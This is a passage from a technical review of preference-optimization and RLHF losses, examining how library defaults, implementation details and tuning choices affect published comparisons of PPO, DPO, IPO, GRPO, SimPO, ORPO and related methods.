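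In the ablation on GPT-2 and Anthropic HH, removing the clip lowered accuracy at ranking pairs from 0.56 to 0.48 and raised the KL divergence per token from 0.79 to 60.9. Plain DPO, which has no ratios to clip, reached 0.56 with a divergence of 1.1. Clipping therefore prevents a problem that the ratios introduce, and the ablation doesn't show that DPO needed it. Even with the clip, taking five steps per batch instead of three raised the divergence above 60.

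P²O ranked pairs more accurately than DPO in six of nine comparisons, by two to eight points, across three datasets and three models of up to a billion parameters. It tied once and lost twice. Both losses were on the Orca dataset, where P²O scored 0.63 against DPO's 0.77 with the 355-million-parameter model and 0.73 against 0.80 with the largest. Each run used 400 training pairs and 100 test pairs, so each accuracy has a standard error of four or five points.

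## Differences between published losses and library code

In the original PPO experiments, the average score collapsed without clipping, which made clipping seem to be why the method worked. In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) then compared OpenAI's standard PPO code with the published algorithm. They found nine changes that the PPO paper omits or barely mentions and that the corresponding TRPO code lacks. Some change what training optimizes, by clipping the critic's predictions or by rescaling and clipping the rewards. Others concern the inputs, the network's initial weights and activation functions, the size of the gradient and the learning-rate schedule.

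### PPO and TRPO with the same extras

Engstrom and colleagues trained simulated robots with both algorithms, with and without the extra changes, and also ran PPO with the extras but without the clip. Each average reward comes from at least 80 agents:

| Algorithm | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the extras | 3292 | 2513 | 806 |
| PPO without them | 2735 | 2142 | 674 |
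| TRPO with the extras | 3050 | 2466 | 1030 |
| TRPO without them | 2791 | 2043 | 586 |
| PPO with the extras, no clipping | 2867 | 2371 | 831 |

The usual comparison is between the first and fourth rows. On Walker2d, the extras account for all of PPO's 501-point lead, since PPO without them scores slightly below TRPO. They account for 371 of the 470 points on Hopper and 132 of the 220 on Humanoid.

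Engstrom and colleagues conclude that the choice between PPO and TRPO has no significant effect once the extras are the same. Humanoid is an exception, because PPO leads there without the extras and TRPO leads with them, and the 95% confidence intervals don't overlap in either case. The comparison slightly favours TRPO, because its settings search also covered which extras to switch on, while PPO kept OpenAI's configuration.

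Engstrom and colleagues ran a full ablation on only four of the nine changes because they lacked the computing power to test them all. They trained agents with all 16 combinations of the four, using five random seeds and a learning-rate search for each. Reward scaling, the initial weights and a decaying learning rate each mattered a great deal. They did not list the fourth change, clipping the critic's predictions, among those that mattered.

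The last row of the table seems to contradict the original PPO ablation, but the settings in the appendix partly explain the difference. The best learning rate for the policy was 5 to 7.5 times lower without the clip than with it. On these tasks, small steps can evidently provide much of the clip's benefit. Deleting the clip from an existing configuration and changing nothing else therefore can't be expected to give the same result.

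### Rebuilding OpenAI's summarization work

In 2020 OpenAI used RLHF to train models to summarize Reddit posts, and other groups had trouble reproducing its pipeline. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues rebuilt the pipeline in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), using Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, four seeds per size and one learning rate throughout. Their two larger models outperformed the 1.3-billion-parameter model OpenAI had released. With GPT-3.5 as the judge, the best 6.9B model's summaries beat human-written ones nearly 80% of the time.

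They list 25 details of the data, the reward model and PPO. They ablated only one of them, so the case for the rest is mostly reasoning, but for several the reasoning is strong:

- **Padding.** Programs fill short responses up to a common length with a padding token. Many reuse the end-of-text token for this and then exclude all padding from the loss. The real end-of-text token drops out with it, so the model never learns to stop.
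- **Dropout.** This technique switches off random parts of the network during training, so the same token gets a different probability on every pass. PPO's importance ratios then differ from 1 before the policy has changed at all, and the KL estimate becomes unreliable.
- **Unfinished summaries.** The reward model learns to score only the end-of-text token, and its outputs at other tokens are almost always negative and mean nothing. A summary that never reaches the end therefore has no valid score, and the code gives it −1.

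The last rule changes the reward function that PPO maximizes, and it penalizes unfinished summaries only if finished ones usually score above −1. In two examples in the paper, finished summaries from the 1B fine-tuned model score −3.4 and −4.0 under the 6.9B reward model. On those prompts, a summary that ran to the length limit without finishing would have earned a higher reward.

The detail that Huang and colleagues did ablate is reward whitening. With $\mu$ and $s$ for the mean and standard deviation of all token rewards in a minibatch, the optional step replaces each reward $r$ with

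$$r'=\frac{r-\mu}{s}+\mu.$$

Models trained with whitening wrote shorter summaries and won fewer comparisons, though at equal lengths the two versions did about equally well. The whitening formula may explain the shorter summaries, because it divides each reward's deviation from the mean by $s$ but adds the mean back undivided. A reward of zero therefore becomes $\mu(1-1/s)$. Suppose every summary has 30 tokens and earns 3 at the last token and 0 elsewhere. Then $\mu=0.1$ and $s\approx0.54$, and each zero becomes about −0.086. Unless the padding after a summary receives the same amount, each extra token lowers the total reward, so a model can increase its total by writing less.

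The same code with different seeds also produced very different policies. Two of the 1B runs reached KL divergences of about 50 and 85. They scored higher on the RLHF objective than the other runs, but GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to the human ones less than 20% of the time. One of these policies learned to write sentences without spaces.

Huang and colleagues also trained DPO models on the same pairs, in the same order, as their reward models. In its derivation, DPO fits the same Bradley-Terry model as the reward models, but its implicit reward ranked held-out pairs less accurately than they did at all three model sizes and with all four seeds. Huang and colleagues suspect this is partly because the reward model's loss acts on one token per response, whereas DPO has to shift the probabilities of many tokens to express the same difference in reward.

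The name "PPO" is ambiguous even within one library. According to the release notes in NewReleases' *pypi trl 0.9.3*, TRL gained a second, experimental PPO trainer that was "more aligned with OpenAI's PPO implementation". An experiment reported as using "PPO in TRL" around then could have run either trainer.

### The IPO correction

IPO replaces DPO's log-sigmoid with a squared error. If $d$ is the chosen response's log-ratio of policy to reference minus the rejected one's, the loss is

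$$\Big(d-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2,$$

which gives the gap a finite target even when every label agrees. TRL added it in release 0.7.5, as NewReleases' *IPO & KTO & cDPO loss, DPOTrainer* records. A copy of the code from 2 January 2024, in Clay-Atlas' *direct preference optimization dpo* (2024), has IPO as one of four options in the DPO trainer's loss function. Like DPO, it received log-probabilities summed over tokens, but IPO's authors had intended averages. Hugging Face changed this in release 0.7.11, and the notes in NewReleases' *DPO important fixes* report "consistent results" in new experiments.

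Calling the first version a bug is a little unfair, because it summed the log-probabilities of a response's tokens, as IPO's formula requires for a language model. The learning curves from the IPO paper that Argilla's *RLHF and alternatives* (2024) reprints come from a problem with three single actions, where sums and averages are the same, so they can't show which one to use. The corrected loss uses the intended average, but it departs from the derivation in the same way as length-normalized DPO.

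The correction also changed what $\beta$ meant, much as dividing by length does in DPO. If both responses have $L$ tokens, summing with $\beta$ is the same as averaging with $\beta L$, apart from a scale factor on the loss. Hugging Face was comparing DPO, IPO and KTO on two models, Zephyr and OpenHermes, using a fixed learning rate and ten values of $\beta$ from 0.01 to 0.9, as described in *Comparing Preference Alignment Algorithms*. For 300-token responses, summing with $\beta$ in that range is equivalent to averaging with $\beta$ between 3 and 270. The two ranges don't overlap, so no setting in the sweep would have had the same target before and after the correction.

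| $\beta=0.1$, 300 tokens | Target gap over the response | Target gap per token |
|---|---|---|
| Sums | 5 | 0.017 |
| Averages | 1,500 | 5 |

No sensible policy reaches a gap of 5 per token, so at this $\beta$ the finite target that distinguishes IPO from DPO has almost no effect under the averaged loss. A more realistic target of 0.2 per token requires $\beta=2.5$, which is well outside the sweep.

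Argilla reports that IPO did well in Hugging Face's comparison on Zephyr but not on OpenHermes. In March 2024, Argilla was still telling readers to install TRL's development version because of "a discrepancy". At this response length, anyone who trained with an earlier release used a per-token target 300 times lower than someone who trained with a later one, even if both their papers reported only "IPO, $\beta=0.1$".

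The default loss in TRL's DPO trainer still sums token log-probabilities. In a pull request, the developer BrownianNotion proposes adding Tülu 3's length-normalized version as an option.

### Library defaults for GRPO

The default loss in TRL's GRPO trainer has changed too. The KL coefficient was 0.04 by default when Vojnovic and Yun wrote, but by October 2025 the penalty was off by default, according to *ENIGMA* (2025), which trains with TRL. According to a forum thread from July 2025 or earlier, *Huggingface trl GRPO loss is always zero*, the default averaging rule at that time was an option named bnpo, which isn't the rule in the GRPO paper. Bnpo divides the summed token losses by the number of response tokens that one device is processing, and training then averages over devices.

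Take a group of four responses to one prompt. The right answer has 100 tokens, and the three wrong ones have 100, 300 and 500. With GRPO's normalization, the advantages are 1.73 and three times −0.58. On fresh samples, each token's coefficient on $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$, multiplied by 1,000, is:

| Token in | GRPO as published | bnpo, one device | bnpo, two devices | Constant divisor (1,000 tokens) |
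|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 4.33 | 1.73 | 4.33 | 0.43 |
| Wrong, 100 tokens | −1.44 | −0.58 | −1.44 | −0.14 |
| Wrong, 300 tokens | −0.48 | −0.58 | −0.36 | −0.14 |
| Wrong, 500 tokens | −0.29 | −0.58 | −0.36 | −0.14 |

In the third column, the first device holds the two short responses and the second holds the two long ones. Moving from one device to two quadruples the weight of a token in the right answer relative to a token in the longest wrong answer, even though the configuration file is the same. With one response per device, bnpo becomes the published formula.

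The forum thread began with a user asking why the loss was zero. The answer was that the advantages in a group sum to zero, so only the KL penalty contributes to the loss. That is true of the published formula but not of per-token rules such as bnpo, which gives the example batch a loss of 0.35 on one device. The first logged loss of a run without a KL penalty can therefore help show which rule the code applied.

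*ENIGMA* uses the constant divisor, which is TRL's `dr_grpo` option. But it also divides the advantages by the group's standard deviation, which Dr. GRPO was designed to avoid. TRL controls the two separately, so choosing `dr_grpo` does not turn off the division by standard deviation.

Clipping settings can also be misleading. *ENIGMA* clips the ratio for whole responses, with $\epsilon=0.1$. If that ratio is a geometric mean over tokens, as in GSPO, this band is more than a hundred times as wide as the one Yao and colleagues used and would rarely clip anything. When generation and optimization steps are aligned, TRL's code uses the detached current log-probabilities in place of the old ones, so the ratio is exactly 1 and $\epsilon$ has no effect.

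The trainer determines where the KL penalty is applied. GRPO adds an estimate of the KL divergence to the loss. According to version 1.9.0 of Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, TRL's trainer for RLOO, a policy-gradient method whose baseline is the mean reward of the other responses, subtracts the K1 estimate from the reward. Both trainers call the coefficient beta, so moving a configuration from one to the other changes the gradient even though the value of beta stays the same.

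Another widely used library, verl, makes the averaging rule a separate argument of every policy loss, so there too the name of a loss does not determine the token weights. NVIDIA's library NeMo RL reads its settings from a file and applies any changes given on the command line. According to NVIDIA's *An In-depth Walkthrough of GRPO in NeMo RL*, it loads a default file if the user names none. Recovering the loss then requires both the command that started the run and the matching version of the default file.

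### What a paper needs to report

*ENIGMA* mixes settings, but it is a good example of how to report them. One short appendix gives the divisor, the KL coefficient, the scaling of the advantages, the level and width of the clip, and the source of the old log-probabilities. The paper refers to TRL's documentation for the exact formulas, which helps only readers who know which version to consult.

To reconstruct a trained loss, a reader needs:

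- **Averaging:** the divisor, its value if constant, and whether the code computes it per response, per device or over the whole batch.
- **Advantages:** the baseline, the set of rewards behind the standard deviation, and any constant added to it.
- **KL penalty:** the coefficient, the estimator, its place in the reward or the loss, and any importance weight or stop-gradient.
- **Clipping:** the bounds, whether they apply to tokens or responses, and the number of optimizer steps per batch.
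- **Preference pairs:** sums or averages, and the coefficient on every term.
- **Masks:** which tokens count, and what happens to responses that hit the length limit.
- **Software:** the version or commit, with the full settings after all defaults and overrides.

Even when a paper prints the right formula, the loss used in training can depend on the library version. The TRL changelog at Safety CLI lists a fix for a bug that had set the coefficient of an auxiliary loss to zero in four preference trainers. If researchers used an affected version with this loss switched on, the formula in their paper would include a term that had no effect on training.

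Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, ties every reported number to a run manifest, a file recording how the run was set up, which readers can compare line by line with their own. But the same settings can produce different updates after a library changes. Authors could help readers detect this by also publishing one small batch with its log-probabilities, rewards, masks and device layout, together with the loss and token coefficients that their code returns. Readers could then run the batch through another version and compare the results. Lambert counts wrong masking and stale caches among the hardest bugs in this kind of training because they raise no error. A published batch would expose a wrong mask inside the loss function, but not a stale cache elsewhere in the training loop.

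## Controlled comparisons of preference losses

Scores from different papers are a poor guide to which loss is better, because papers can use the same name for different losses and usually train on different data. Several studies have therefore trained models with many different losses in a single codebase on the same data. Even then, the ranking often depends on how the researchers choose each loss's coefficients.

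### Seven components of ten losses

*RainbowPO* (Zhao, Winata and colleagues, 2024) describes DPO and nine related methods as combinations of seven components. Earlier sections covered four of these: dividing by length, adding a margin, changing or dropping the reference policy, and adding the likelihood of the chosen response. The fifth is the link function, which turns a margin into a loss; DPO uses a log-sigmoid and IPO uses a square. The sixth, contextual scaling, multiplies each margin by a factor that is larger where the reference policy's next-token distribution is more concentrated. The seventh, rejection sampling, changes which of the model's answers go into the preference pairs without changing the loss.

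They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on its own answers to UltraFeedback prompts. A reward model scored five answers to each prompt, and the best and worst became the pair. Two judges, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama-3-70B, then compared the trained models on AlpacaEval 2, with and without length control. The table gives the average change over these four win rates, in points:

| Component | Added to DPO | Added to length-normalized DPO |
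|---|---|---|
| Length normalization | +1.76 | – |
| Mixed reference policy | +0.04 | +1.59 |
| Contextual scaling | +0.16 | +0.35 |
| Rejection sampling | +0.09 | −0.93 |
| Margin | −0.74 | −0.51 |
| Squared loss, as in IPO | −1.21 | – |
| Likelihood term | – | −2.26 |

With GPT-4 Turbo as judge, the standard errors are about 0.8 points for length-controlled win rates and 1.5 points for raw win rates. These errors account only for the choice of test questions, not for variation between training runs, so the smallest effects in the table could easily be due to chance.

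The paper's introduction counts four components as effective, but the final method, RainbowPO, combines only three: length normalization, a mixed reference policy and contextual scaling. The fourth is apparently rejection sampling, although the paper's conclusion lists it among the components that brought no improvement. The ablation removes one component at a time:

| Model | GPT-4, length-controlled (%) | GPT-4, raw (%) | Llama, length-controlled (%) | Llama, raw (%) | Average length |
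|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RainbowPO | 51.66 | 47.92 | 63.94 | 59.69 | 1,878 |
| Without the mixed reference | 50.52 | 47.49 | 64.64 | 60.43 | 1,886 |
| Without contextual scaling | 48.52 | 45.88 | 63.37 | 59.95 | 1,919 |
| Without length normalization | 45.68 | 42.43 | 57.43 | 58.01 | 2,108 |

Only length normalization has a clear effect with both judges. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, the model does better without the mixed reference policy. Contextual scaling has a much larger effect with one judge than with the other.

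Zhao and colleagues added the components one at a time, tuning only the newest at each step and using AlpacaEval 2 to guide the tuning. RainbowPO therefore had more chances than DPO to fit the benchmark. After one epoch, RainbowPO scored 48.08% and SimPO scored 47.96%. RainbowPO's three-point lead appeared only after three epochs. The study covers one base model and one benchmark.

### SimPO's margin as a reference policy

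Adding a margin to DPO did not help in these experiments, and larger margins performed worse. SimPO, which has no reference policy, does benefit from a margin. Zhao and colleagues explain the difference by interpreting SimPO's margin as a substitute for the reference policy.

$\Delta$ is the chosen response's average log-probability per token minus the rejected response's. Length-normalized DPO applies the sigmoid to $\beta(\Delta_\theta-\Delta_{\text{ref}})$, and SimPO applies it to $\beta\Delta_\theta-\gamma$. The two are identical if $\Delta_{\text{ref}}=\gamma/\beta$ for every pair. SimPO is therefore length-normalized DPO with a hypothetical reference policy that ranks every pair correctly by the same margin.

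For some datasets, no such policy exists. For example, suppose annotators rank three responses $a$, $b$, $c$. If the gaps from $a$ to $b$ and from $b$ to $c$ are equal, the gap from $a$ to $c$ is twice as large. This problem doesn't arise here because each prompt has only one pair.

The algebra doesn't explain why this reference policy should work well, but it did suggest an experiment. One can blend the imaginary reference with the real one:

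$$\beta\Delta_\theta-\alpha\beta\Delta_{\text{ref}}-(1-\alpha)\gamma.$$

Setting $\alpha=0$ gives SimPO and $\alpha=1$ gives length-normalized DPO. An intermediate value, which blends the two losses, beat both. With GPT-4 Turbo as judge, the blend raised the length-controlled win rate from length-normalized DPO's 44.3% to 47.5%. With Llama-3-70B, the gain was half a point, and the raw win rate fell by 0.9 points. The blend also has two more coefficients to tune than length-normalized DPO.

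### ORPO and ASFT in two stages

ORPO and ASFT normally train in one stage. They add a preference loss to the ordinary fine-tuning loss and need no reference policy. Both work with the odds of a response, $p/(1-p)$, where $p$ is the geometric mean of its token probabilities. With $r$ for the logarithm of the odds, the preference parts are

$$\text{ORPO: } -\log\sigma(r_w-r_l),\qquad \text{ASFT: } -\log\sigma(r_w)-\log\sigma(-r_l).$$

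Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, moved the fine-tuning loss into a separate first stage. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback and measured length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

| Training | ORPO (%) | ASFT (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One stage, as published | 14.8 | 14.5 |
| Fine-tuning, then the full loss | 13.4 | 11.4 |
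| Fine-tuning, then the preference part alone | 24.1 | 16.4 |

DPO after the same fine-tuning reached 23.4%, so adding the separate stage raised ORPO to about DPO's level. In the one-stage runs, the best weight on the preference part was 1.0, the largest value tested. Raising that weight further approaches dropping the fine-tuning loss, so a wider search might have closed some of the gap.

They also multiplied the log-odds by a coefficient $\beta$, as DPO does with its log-ratios. In a second setup, with a larger fine-tuning dataset, tuning $\beta$ instead of leaving it at 1 added 3.5 points for ORPO and 8.3 for ASFT.

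### Pairwise and pointwise losses

With every loss in this form, Gorbatovski and colleagues compared eight of them, searching over $\beta$ and usually over several learning rates. Four are pairwise, meaning that only the difference between the two responses' scores enters the loss. The other four, which the paper calls pointwise, also push each response's score up or down on its own. The table gives the best length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for two Llama models, Arena-Hard win rates for the larger one, and average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks for Qwen2.5-14B:

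| Loss | Type | AlpacaEval 2, 3B (%) | AlpacaEval 2, 8B (%) | Arena-Hard, 8B (%) | Mathematics, 14B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Pairwise | 11.4 | 26.8 | 19.0 | 32.8 |
| IPO | Pairwise | 11.2 | 28.2 | 19.1 | 32.3 |
| SimPO | Pairwise | 10.6 | 27.7 | 21.5 | 31.5 |
| ORPO | Pairwise | 10.7 | 28.3 | 20.9 | 32.8 |
| APO-Zero | Pointwise | 10.4 | 23.2 | 17.3 | 30.8 |
| NCA | Pointwise | 10.3 | 23.2 | 15.1 | 30.8 |
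| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 10.6 | 23.2 | 15.2 | 31.0 |
| ASFT | Pointwise | 10.6 | 20.8 | 13.5 | 30.8 |

Gorbatovski and colleagues conclude that, once tuned, the other losses perform about as well as DPO or worse, and that whether a loss is pairwise or pointwise matters most. At 8B and 14B, every pairwise loss beats every pointwise one. Mistral 7B shows the same split on the instruction benchmarks. At 3B the two groups overlap, and on an easy summarization task seven of the eight losses win 90% to 93% of comparisons.

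A permutation test compared the split between pairwise and pointwise losses with all 70 ways of dividing the eight losses into two groups of four. At 8B parameters, the observed split gave the largest gap on every metric, so the p-value was 1/70 (about 0.014), the smallest this test can produce. Because the test treats each loss as one data point, it can't distinguish the effect of being pairwise from that of anything else the four pairwise losses share. The split is also slightly imperfect because Cal-DPO combines DPO's pairwise term with two pointwise terms.

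A sharper test keeps the score fixed and changes only how it enters the loss. ORPO and ASFT are one such pair, and the paper adds two more for Qwen2.5-14B. With AlphaPO's score, a power of the average token probability, the pairwise version reached 31.6% in mathematics and the pointwise version 29.2%. With a score derived from the forward KL divergence, they reached 28.4% and 27.5%. These pairs support the paper's claim about ranking type. But the forward-KL results also count against its other claim, that the choice of score is secondary, because replacing DPO's score with the forward-KL one lowered the result by 4.4 points, far more than the 0.9-point difference between the pairwise and pointwise forward-KL versions.

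The proposed explanation is that pointwise losses use part of the model's capacity to adjust the absolute level of a prompt's scores, which comparisons can't determine. Suppose the chosen response has a score of 3 and the rejected one a score of 1. A pairwise log-sigmoid loss raises the first and lowers the second, each with a weight of 0.12. ASFT, a pointwise loss, raises the first with a weight of 0.05 and lowers the second with a weight of 0.73, mostly because the prompt's scores are high overall.

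Gorbatovski and colleagues argue that this does little harm on easy tasks, where the model has plenty of capacity, and makes little difference on hard ones, where the model has too little capacity even to adjust the level. Small networks trained on artificial data did show the largest gap at intermediate sizes. For language models, though, the paper doesn't measure difficulty independently of the results that difficulty is supposed to explain.

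### Twenty variants with five seeds each

Neither study repeated the full training of each loss with several seeds. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, published in March, did so for DPO and 19 variants, training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on pairs that the model had generated from GSM8K's training problems. Some of the accuracies on GSM8K's test set were:

| Loss | Mean (%) | Standard deviation | Difference from DPO | p-value |
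|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.89 | 0.60 | +4.12 | 0.013 |
| DPO-Positive | 53.62 | 1.80 | +3.85 | 0.019 |
| IPO | 52.36 | 0.75 | +2.59 | 0.061 |
| KTO | 50.48 | 2.11 | +0.71 | 0.62 |
| DPO | 49.76 | 2.27 | – | – |
| AlphaPO | 41.68 | 5.13 | −8.08 | 0.020 |
| SimPO | 38.23 | 2.12 | −11.54 | below 0.0001 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two losses were equally good. Among 19 comparisons, one or two small p-values are likely by chance, so Li divided the usual threshold of 0.05 by 19 and required a p-value below 0.0026. Only the comparison with SimPO met this threshold, and SimPO was worse. Li concludes that practitioners can safely use plain DPO and estimates that the choice of loss changes results by about 1 point, compared with about 50 for model size.

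### What the null result can show

A p-value above the threshold means only that the data don't rule out that the losses perform equally well. The 95% confidence interval for ORPO's lead over DPO is about 1 to 7 points, or about −2 to 10 when widened to allow for 19 comparisons.

Li's claim that five seeds give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 1 point is inconsistent with the reported standard deviations. If both losses vary between seeds as much as DPO does, a true difference of 1 point would pass the corrected threshold about 1% of the time. The difference would have to be nearly 8 points to have an 80% chance of being detected.

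Showing that two losses are equivalent requires a different test. The confidence interval for their difference must lie entirely within a limit chosen beforehand as too small to matter, such as 1 point in either direction. No variant could have passed with that limit, because the standard error of DPO's mean alone is 1 point. With this much variation, two losses that really were equal would need about 90 seeds each to have an 80% chance of passing.

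The published figures suggest that the losses differ in accuracy, even without SimPO and AlphaPO, the two lowest. If the other 18 losses had the same true accuracy, their means would differ only because of variation between seeds. An analysis of variance compares the spread of the means with the variation between seeds and gives a ratio of 5.1, whereas chance alone would produce a ratio above 1.8 only one time in twenty. The estimated standard deviation of the true accuracies is about 2 points, with DPO near the middle. Five seeds are enough to detect that spread but not to identify which losses beat DPO.

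The two leading losses, ORPO and DPO-Positive, both include a term that helps keep the likelihood of the chosen response high. Pang and colleagues gained eleven points on GSM8K by adding a likelihood term, but adding one lowered Zhao and colleagues' scores on AlpacaEval 2. This fits the earlier pattern that such a term helps most when the chosen answers are known to be correct.

### Faults in the seeds, settings and labels

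All these calculations assume that the five runs were independent, but they may not have been. A PyTorch component that orders the training examples uses seed 0 by default, and Li's code did not pass it the run's seed. As a result, DPO at 1.5B scored exactly 51.18% with every seed in the core experiments.

An appendix reports that 12 of the 20 variants had identical final losses across all five seeds. Yet every variant's accuracy varied across seeds, which should not happen with identical training and greedy decoding. It is unclear what differed between those runs.

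Li fixed the fault and retrained five methods at 1.5B parameters with three seeds each. Before the fix, DPO, IPO and KTO differed by at most 1.2 points, close to the 1 point that Li attributes to the loss. Afterwards they differed by up to 3.2 points, and IPO's worst seed beat DPO's best by 2.4 points.

A simpler possible explanation for SimPO's result is that Li set $\beta$ too low. Li says the variants used their published default settings, but the appendix gives $\beta=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.5$ for SimPO. In *Pre-DPO*, Pan, Shen and colleagues (2025) tried $\beta$ values of 2.0 and 2.5 for SimPO and found 2.5 best in all four of their settings. Gorbatovski and colleagues found 20 best for mathematics with two Qwen2.5 models, 200 times Li's value. On the 7B model, their best $\beta$ for DPO was 0.1, the same value Li used for DPO.

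As with length-normalized DPO, a $\beta$ of 0.1 is too small for per-token averages to change the pair weights much. With $\gamma=0.5$, every pair has a weight of about 0.6 whether or not the model already ranks it correctly. Li's SimPO therefore raises the likelihood of chosen responses and lowers that of rejected ones almost uniformly across pairs, with no reference policy to limit the changes. This is close to the unlikelihood training that failed for Rafailov and colleagues.

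With the same listed settings, SimPO led at 7B with 85.82%, against 83.85% for DPO. Li treats this as a reversal of rankings with scale, but the lead depends on the scoring method, which requires a prescribed answer format. Under flexible extraction, which also looks for a number in other formats, DPO scores 84.99% and SimPO scores 80.97%, fourth of five methods. Li did not repeat the 7B runs after fixing the seeds, so each figure comes from a single training run.

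The 7B models were also the only ones in the core comparison trained with LoRA, which updates small added matrices instead of all the weights. To rule this out as the cause, Li compared LoRA with full training at 3B and found almost no difference. The original scores are suspiciously close, since supervised fine-tuning got 18.04% and SimPO 6.90% under both methods, which means each had exactly as many correct answers with LoRA as with full training.

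Li also ran three GRPO-type losses, including CISPO, which did best in other comparisons of clipping rules. At 1.5B parameters, CISPO scored 5.2%, compared with 31.2% for the untrained model. Between 73% and 85% of its ratios were outside the clipping band, and the logged KL divergence was undefined. Ratios start at 1 on fresh samples, so the low score probably reflects a fault in the run rather than a weakness of the loss.

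Some variants may not be the losses their names suggest. Li lists ODPO as "Online DPO", but Zhao and colleagues describe it as DPO with a margin. Li also lists RDPO as a "robust divergence penalty", whereas R-DPO in the literature adds a length penalty. The code may be correct and these descriptions loose, but anyone relying on a particular variant's result should compare its loss function with the original paper.

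### One loss with many settings

*The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues, October 2026) examines how much settings alone can matter. The study kept the DPO loss fixed and varied $\beta$ and the learning rate on five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. At 4B, the best and worst settings were 295 Elo points apart, so the best model would win about 85% of direct comparisons against the worst. DPO's whole gain over the fine-tuned starting model was 176 points, and the worst settings left the model below where it started.

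Settings for $\beta$ and learning rate also transferred poorly between model sizes and datasets. Nine combinations were tested on all five models. Their rankings on chat benchmarks agreed between the two smallest models and among the three largest, but every correlation between a smaller model's rankings and a larger model's was negative, from −0.13 to −0.72. For the 8B and 14B models, the combination that was best on one preference dataset was the worst of the nine on another.

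This offers another explanation for Li's reversal. Li used one learning rate and one $\beta$ per loss at every scale. If the best settings for a loss change with model size, the ranking of two losses at fixed settings can reverse even if neither is inherently better at scale.

Validation loss was a poor guide to good settings. On chat benchmarks, settings chosen by validation loss averaged 0.62 on a scale from 0 (the best combination) to 1 (the worst). Rankings after 30% of training were much more useful, and their correlations with the final ranking ranged from 0.63 to 0.90. Mahadik and colleagues trained each configuration with only one seed, so some of the reversals may be noise. The best $\beta$ on their main dataset, 0.01, was also the lowest value in the common grid.

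### Seventeen algorithms on one budget

In *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025) compared 17 algorithms in more than 3,500 runs, using a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on summarization and on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. For each task, they tuned every method over the same 27 combinations of three hyperparameters, with three values for each. The top group consisted of IPO, DPO, REINFORCE, GRPO and imitation of the best of several samples.

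The DPO runs in this study used new preferences collected during training, so their result doesn't carry over directly to DPO on a fixed dataset. The win rates are also too noisy to rank methods within the top group, since each comes from 200 prompts and a judge that is right 70% of the time. If the judge's errors are equally likely in both directions, a true difference of 10 points between two algorithms shrinks to an observed difference of 4. The true win rates would have to be about 25 points apart for the observed difference to reach two standard errors, assuming independent sampling errors.

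### Where the results agree

The table compares the four losses that recur most often. The first row shows Zhao and colleagues' results after one epoch, the next two rows come from Gorbatovski and colleagues, and the last two come from Li.

| Model and test | DPO (%) | IPO (%) | SimPO (%) | ORPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, AlpacaEval 2 | 38.0 | 34.8 | 48.0 | 22.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, AlpacaEval 2 | 26.8 | 28.2 | 27.7 | 28.3 |
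| Qwen2.5-14B, mathematics | 32.8 | 32.3 | 31.5 | 32.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, GSM8K | 49.8 | 52.4 | 38.2 | 53.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GSM8K | 83.9 | 81.4 | 85.8 | – |

ORPO ranks last in the first row, where it left the model's win rate unchanged, and first in the fourth. SimPO has the highest score in two rows and the lowest in two others. DPO and IPO are never more than four points apart. Scores are closest together in the second and third rows, which come from the study that tuned $\beta$ for every loss. No loss beats DPO in every row, and much of the difference between the pairwise losses seems to come from their settings and the starting model.

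The starting model also matters in Pan and colleagues' tuned comparison. On AlpacaEval 2, SimPO beat DPO by 2.6 and 9.9 points when training began from base models with light fine-tuning, but was slightly behind when training began from finished instruction-following models. Pan and colleagues suggest that length normalization had less to correct with the instruction-following models because the two responses in each pair were closer in length.

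### What equal tuning could mean

Giving every loss the same hyperparameter values is the simplest rule, but it can leave some losses much further from their best settings than others, as with SimPO's $\beta$.

Giving each algorithm the same number of tuning runs is fairer, but the choice of ranges can still affect the comparison. In 30 of the 45 best configurations that Spangher and colleagues list, the learning rate is the lowest they tried, so many of the algorithms might have done better at a lower one. Well-known losses also have an advantage because earlier papers have already narrowed down their good settings.

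Searching hyperparameters until each loss stops improving avoids fixed ranges but gives some losses many more attempts. For mathematics, Gorbatovski and colleagues' grid has 24 combinations for DPO and at least 264 for SimPO, which also has a margin to tune. The best of many noisy scores is too high on average, and the excess grows with the number of attempts. If all combinations were equally good and their scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of 24 would be about 1.9 points above the true value and the best of 264 about 2.8. Retraining the selected configuration with new seeds and testing it on new questions would remove this bias.

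Even after the search is complete, the ranking depends on whether one reports each loss's best score or an average over its best configurations. On the 8B Llama model, ORPO had the best top score of the four pairwise losses, at 28.3%, and DPO had the worst, at 26.8%. When scores were averaged over each loss's three best configurations, ORPO came last at 25.7%, below DPO at 26.2%.
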